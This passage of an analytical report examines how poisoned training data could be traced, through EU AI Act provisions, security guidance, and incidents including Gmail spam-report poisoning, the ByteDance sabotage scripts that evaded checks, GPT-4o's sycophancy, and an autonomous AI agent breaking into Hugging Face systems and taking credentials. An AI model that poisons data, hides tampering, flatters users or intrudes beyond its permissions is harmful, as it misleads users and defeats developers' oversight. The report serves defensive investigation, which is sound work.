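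The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the amending law, which left the clause on the origin of data unchanged. Smaller firms may now describe their data on a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to draw up. The amendments also allow providers to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but providers must delete the data once they have finished, which would erase the evidence if poison had entered through it.

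Most of these rules would not apply to the road-sign developer anyway. Motor vehicles have their own safety legislation, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so equivalent duties may come later.

The amending law gives the EU's AI Office a new power to order operators of the systems it supervises, such as AI built into very large online platforms, to retain all data and documents needed to check compliance. This power would be more useful to investigators, but an order would protect only the files that still exist when it is issued.

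Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have also had to publish a summary of their training content. The Commission's template for this summary has separate headings for third-party datasets, scraped web pages and data from users, but it describes the training set only as a whole.

### Logs of use and records of training data

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These logs are meant to help the provider and its customers notice risks and monitor how the system behaves in use, not to record the history of the training data.

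In the road-sign case, an operating log could record the time of the misreading, the model version, the car's answer and possibly the picture. It would not show that the vendor had replaced its January files, because that happened on the developer's servers, separately from any car's operation.

Operating logs and dataset records can overlap when field data goes into retraining. If a car's activity log includes the hash of each picture the car uploaded, the log also serves as an ingestion record for those pictures. The same applies to a chatbot's log of user ratings. But a provider who deletes logs after the minimum six months could lose April's upload records in October, while the pictures remain in the training set. To keep the pictures traceable, the developer has to copy their source and dates into the dataset's own records before the operating log is deleted.

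### Guidance, standards and bills of materials

The most complete recommendations are in the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies. In addition to the signed, append-only ledger, the agencies recommend that whoever makes a revision sign it, and that developers check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database. The agencies also apply the same security standards to user feedback as to other training data, which matters because feedback often reaches a model through a different team and different tools. For web datasets, they adopt the hash checks and delayed snapshots that Carlini and colleagues proposed, and add that compilers should periodically download their own lists again to look for changes.

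NSA and its partners give less helpful advice on recognising poisoning. They suggest that slow changes in a system's performance probably come from drift, the gradual shift of real-world inputs away from the training data, and that abrupt changes more likely come from an attacker. But a backdoor barely changes overall performance, and coaxed ratings could shift a chatbot as gradually as drift would. An investigator who relied on this rule could dismiss both attacks.

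NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It classifies poisoning by the attacker's aims, knowledge and capabilities, such as control of training data. It recommends the same hash check for web downloads. The taxonomy gives investigators a shared vocabulary, but it is voluntary and wasn't designed to specify which records developers should keep.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI within an organisation, includes a control under which the organisation defines and documents a process for recording the provenance of its data over the life of the data and the system. Auditors can certify that such a process exists. The organisation decides how much detail to record, so a certificate could cover a ledger of individual files or a yearly list of suppliers. The ISO/IEC 5259 series sets out processes for data quality and measures such as accuracy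 and completeness. Road-sign images that all carry the same false label could still score well on many of these measures.

Bill-of-materials formats come from software, where they list a program's components so that users can check whether it contains a faulty one. SPDX 3.0 has a dataset section with fields for how the data was collected and processed, and it can record which datasets a model was trained on. CycloneDX, the other common format, can list datasets with their hashes and owners. Both formats allow an entry for every file, but neither requires it.

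The table compares these texts with the minimal record for one sample.

| Rule or format | Binding? | Hash | Source | Dates | Changes | Link to training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11, Annex IV | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Per dataset | Not required per sample | General methods of labelling and cleaning | System described as a whole |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Not required | Events in use | Not required | Not required |
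| AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider's choice | Provider's choice | Provider's choice | Provider's choice | Provider's choice |
| NSA and partners, 2025 | No | Per item for web lists | Logged path of the data | Signature at ingestion | New entry per altered item | Certificate check before each run |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | No | For web downloads | None | None | None | None |
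| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but auditors certify it | Organisation's choice | Organisation's own process | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | No | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | No | Per dataset, per file possible | Per dataset, per file possible | Per dataset | Description of processing | Model linked to dataset |

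Article 73 is absent because it concerns evidence after an incident rather than records that a developer keeps beforehand.

### Which of these would separate the two routes

Only the 2025 guidance describes records that could reliably distinguish development-time insertion from field-data contamination for a single sample. If the road-sign developer had followed it completely, the ledger would show where each of the 300 images came from and when it arrived, with the vendor's July replacements as new entries beside the January originals. The developer would still have to choose the fields sensibly, because the guidance recommends logging the path that data follow through the system but doesn't specify separate capture, ingestion and training times. Also, a signature over a whole delivery gives all its files the same date.

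Dataset-level descriptions can still separate the routes if the developer documents each route's data as a separate dataset. Suppose the vendor's delivery and the cars' uploads each have their own bill of materials and list of file hashes. An investigator can then look up which list contains each of the 300 flagged images. If the developer instead merges everything into one folder called "training data, July", a bill of materials for that folder would be equally valid. But it would describe the sources only in general terms, and the investigator could not tell which route any particular image took.

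If the poisoned samples arrived in a re-delivery, a single entry for "vendor images" would cover both the clean and the poisoned versions, so the developer needs a separate entry for each delivery. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes to the system over its life, but a provider could reasonably describe the July retraining without mentioning that 300 of the older files had changed.

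## What real incidents showed about the source of bad data

Few developers keep a full history of each sample, so investigators of real incidents have relied on whatever other records existed. The public cases include attacks by users, mistakes in training and an accusation of sabotage.

### Users who tried to change a system

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Within hours it was posting racist and political messages, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. It had tweeted more than 96,000 times before Microsoft suspended the account (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*). A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". Microsoft apologized and blamed an attack on a specific vulnerability, but did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016).

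Microsoft's chatbot Tay, often cited as an early case of poisoning, may not have learned anything from its attackers. It parroted users at first and later produced offensive messages of its own. Parroting requires no change to the model, and the later messages could have come from earlier text in the same conversation or from Tay's original training data. Microsoft could have checked by sending the same messages to a copy of Tay saved before the release. Similar replies from that copy would have meant that users had exploited an existing weakness. Outsiders could read the public tweets that led up to an offensive reply, but they couldn't tell whether the model had changed.

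Google's account of attacks on Gmail's spam filter is better evidence of poisoning through field data, because the attackers targeted a channel that supplies training labels. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" so that the filter learns to let such emails through. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is dirty-label poisoning, since the emails are real spam and only the labels are false.

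Google could tell how these samples got in without tracing back from a failure, because only users can send "not spam" reports. Each campaign was a burst of reports, so its dates were also easy to find. Bursztein doesn't say how his colleagues separated malicious reports from honest mistakes, whether any campaign changed the filter's behaviour, or who ran them. He recommends limiting how many examples one user can contribute. With a limit of ten, an attacker who wants to add 10,000 false reports needs 1,000 accounts. He also describes black markets that sell accounts in bulk, so a log of account numbers might lead an investigator to a thousand bought or stolen identities.

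His post also has real examples of false flags, which Shan and colleagues discussed only in theory. Google's staff have seen "countless cases" in which attackers boosted someone else's legitimate content with fake activity, either to cover their tracks or to get Google to punish an innocent person. These cases involved ratings and likes instead of training samples, but the same trick would work on an investigator who assumes whoever benefits from the poison must have planted it.

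### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), early usage and feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

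During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

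The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it can't show which part of the update did. That would take ablation, which means retraining with some of the changes left out. If the changes interact, testing them one at a time isn't enough, and with $n$ changes there are

$$2^n$$

possible combinations. For the three changes that OpenAI names, that would be eight versions of the model. OpenAI reports no such test. Replay has the same limit when a developer combines several changes in one release, because it can date a failure to the release without identifying the change responsible.

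Before the launch, a small group of users tried OpenAI's new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The measures OpenAI uses in such user trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the ratings could favour flattery both in training and in the test meant to catch problems with training. A poisoning investigator could easily repeat this mistake, so anyone who suspects a channel needs a test that doesn't rely on data from that channel.

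Nobody has suggested that anyone attacked ChatGPT in April 2025. Most of the approval for its flattering answers was presumably sincere, unlike the coaxed ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

*Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's most detailed root-cause report, explains how staff found the cause of a harmless habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed some odd words asked for a check on them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

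They started with records of ordinary use. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and answers in the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Correcting for the size of each group, as with the flag rates in the road-sign case, gives

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

so Nerdy answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers. A general fashion on the internet would have spread the word more evenly.

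The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could have explained the model's habit of using creature words without any fault in training. So OpenAI staff compared responses the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. They then tracked the habit through training and found that it grew by almost the same proportion in responses written with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI cautiously concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model.

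The habit had also entered the training data. OpenAI reuses some of a model's responses as fine-tuning examples, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many samples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and never offered it in GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had, so the instructions can't have been the only source. The report doesn't separate the effect of the reward signal from that of the reused responses, and OpenAI doesn't describe retraining a model without either one.

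The staff could filter the data because the habit consisted of particular words. A record of which model wrote each sample matters most in subliminal learning, but it would help with goblins too. It would list every sample from a model with the habit, including those with creatures nobody had thought to search for.

### The accusation at ByteDance

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media accused an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, of planting malicious code in its training system. Some posts put the damage at up to $10 million (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model, according to BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The company called some of the claims exaggerated and said its commercial services, including its language models, were unaffected.

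The intern, Tian Keyu, gave his own account in a podcast on 12 October 2026. Two Chinese news sites, Huxiu (虎嗅) and ifeng (凤凰网), compared it with the accusations. Tian admits he interfered with another intern's jobs because, he says, that intern had been shutting down other people's jobs. 凤凰网's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) quotes him as saying he used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze the jobs, about five times in about ten days. He rejects the word "poisoning" and denies the interference lasted two months.

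On the afternoon the podcast came out, former colleagues published a technical report that dates the interference to between March and the end of July 2024. 虎嗅's *双面田柯宇* (2026) sets out the report's claims and warns that they come from one side. The claims fall into two groups, and only the first concerns data.

The first concerns LlamaGen, a research project on generating images from text. The model trained on features that a public language model had computed from captions in advance and that the team kept on shared storage. From mid-March, LlamaGen produced only coloured noise. The researcher in charge spent weeks adjusting settings and checking files. Months later, the code history revealed a function that mixed random noise into the features and then rescaled them to their original size. In symbols, it replaced each list of features $f$ with

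$$\tilde f = \lVert f \rVert_2 \, \frac{f + \epsilon}{\lVert f + \epsilon \rVert_2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise. Because $\tilde f$ has the same length as $f$, automatic checks for abnormal values raised no alarm. A content hash would have changed immediately, provided that someone had saved the original one.

Training recovered once the researcher bypassed the shared storage, downloaded the original files again and locked the permissions. This narrowed the fault to the shared copy, but he had assumed it was a storage error. If the colleagues are right about the function, this was development-time insertion. It had no trigger and stopped the model from learning.

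The second group concerns Goku, a much larger video-generation project. From May to July its training runs kept crashing or diverging, and engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in three shifts to find out why. On 30 July one of them examined a machine that had failed repeatedly and found that someone had altered the sampler in its copy of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. The sampler divides the dataset among the machines. The altered version used the time in nanoseconds, and because the machines' clocks differ slightly, they repeated some samples dozens of times and left out many others.

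This did not require changing the dataset, so its manifest would still have matched. A record linking the run to that dataset version would have been correct but misleading about which samples the model had learned from. The step-by-step hashes that Liu and Sharma propose would have revealed the difference.

Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it at the relevant time. The next day, according to the report, the team found a set of scripts in his personal directory. One reversed the direction of some parameter updates. Another made a process skip a step in the communication between machines, with a probability between $2^{-18}$ and $2^{-21}$ each time. A process would run for an average of 262,000 to 2.1 million such steps before it failed, so a short test on one machine would nearly always pass. A third script restored the old modification times of files it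 had changed, which would have misled anyone who used those times to date the tampering. The colleagues also say that Tian attended the meetings where they discussed the investigation, so he could follow which faults they suspected.

The login record shows that someone used Tian's access, and the scripts show what was in his directory. Neither proves which scripts ran or when, and the two sides disagree on both. Three named former colleagues vouch for the report. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) found that two of them were joint first authors of the Goku project, which makes the report more credible but does not verify its contents. 虎嗅 argues that Tian's motive doesn't fit the evidence. LlamaGen used fewer than 100 processors, and the scripts wasted computing time without freeing it for others, but this argument depends on the scripts being his.

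The courts haven't resolved this either. ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan. The first court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance has appealed. A court can rule on breach of contract without deciding whether anyone altered the LlamaGen features.

### Proving intent and ruling out tampering

A criminal case in Beijing shows how malice can be told apart from accident when nobody disputes the act. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (星岛头条, 2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao Headline, describes an engineer who logged in to an old server in September 2024 and deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training data and models. The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed. He said he thought the data were no longer needed, which was plausible because the company had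 told his own department to move its files elsewhere.

Prosecutors used his messages to rebut his excuse. He had agreed to run an acquaintance's models on the company's computers, and more than a month after the deletion he wrote to the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had been clearing space for the acquaintance's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed. Destroying data is different from poisoning it and much easier to notice, but a contractor accused of adding 300 false labels could offer the same excuse.

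In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, had to determine whether an intruder had altered anything. An autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models or datasets. That is weaker than showing that nobody had tampered with them, which would require comparing every file with a hash that the intruder could not have changed. Developers who had kept a copy of a dataset from before the break-in, or its hashes, could make that comparison themselves.

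### Comparing the cases

| Case | Deliberate? | Suspected route | Published evidence | Time to an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Yes, according to Microsoft | Messages from Twitter users | Company statements | Days |
| Gmail | Yes, according to Google | Users' "not spam" reports | A count of four campaigns | Not given |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | No | Several training changes, including user ratings | Rollback and a dated list of changes | One week |
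| Goblins | No | A reward signal, then reused responses | Traffic shares, comparison of rewards, search of training data | About five months |
| LlamaGen | Alleged | Altered features on shared storage | Code history | Months |
| Goku | Interference partly admitted, extent disputed | Altered library code | Login records, recovered scripts | About three months |

No public investigation of these cases established by evidence how deliberately poisoned data entered a training set. The Gmail case comes closest, but Google could infer the route from the design of its reporting system. The LlamaGen case is the most similar to the road-sign problem, since someone had to work out why a trained model was bad and found altered data, but only the accusers have published the evidence. The strongest investigation, OpenAI's into the goblins, concerned an accident. OpenAI also had the training data, the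 reward scores and the traffic records, and no opponent was trying to mislead it.

The useful clue was often a record kept for another purpose. ChatGPT stored the user's choice of personality to set the style of its answers, and ByteDance logged who used each machine. None of the published accounts mentions traceback tools like those of Shan and colleagues. Investigators compared a bad version with a good one, as with the GPT-4o rollback and the fresh download of LlamaGen's files, or searched for text and code they already suspected. These methods worked because users could see the flattery and the goblins, and engineers could see the noise and the crashes. A backdoor triggered only by a yellow sticker would not have produced such visible symptoms.

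Companies also choose what to publish. Tay failed in public, and users had noticed the goblins before OpenAI explained them. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but commented publicly only in October, after the rumours had spread. The former colleagues published their report two years later, in response to a podcast. A company that found poisoned data from a vendor would have little reason to announce it, and the AI Act would require it to report only serious incidents.

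A simple calculation shows how little the lack of a settled case can prove. Suppose that $N$ companies have suffered deliberate poisoning, that each notices it with probability $d$, and that a company that notices publishes its findings with probability $p$. The chance that the public hears of no case is

$$(1 - dp)^N$$

If 20 companies had been poisoned and both probabilities were 10%, the chance of silence would be $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With no poisoned companies, the chance would be 100%, so the silence only slightly favours the view that such attacks never happen.
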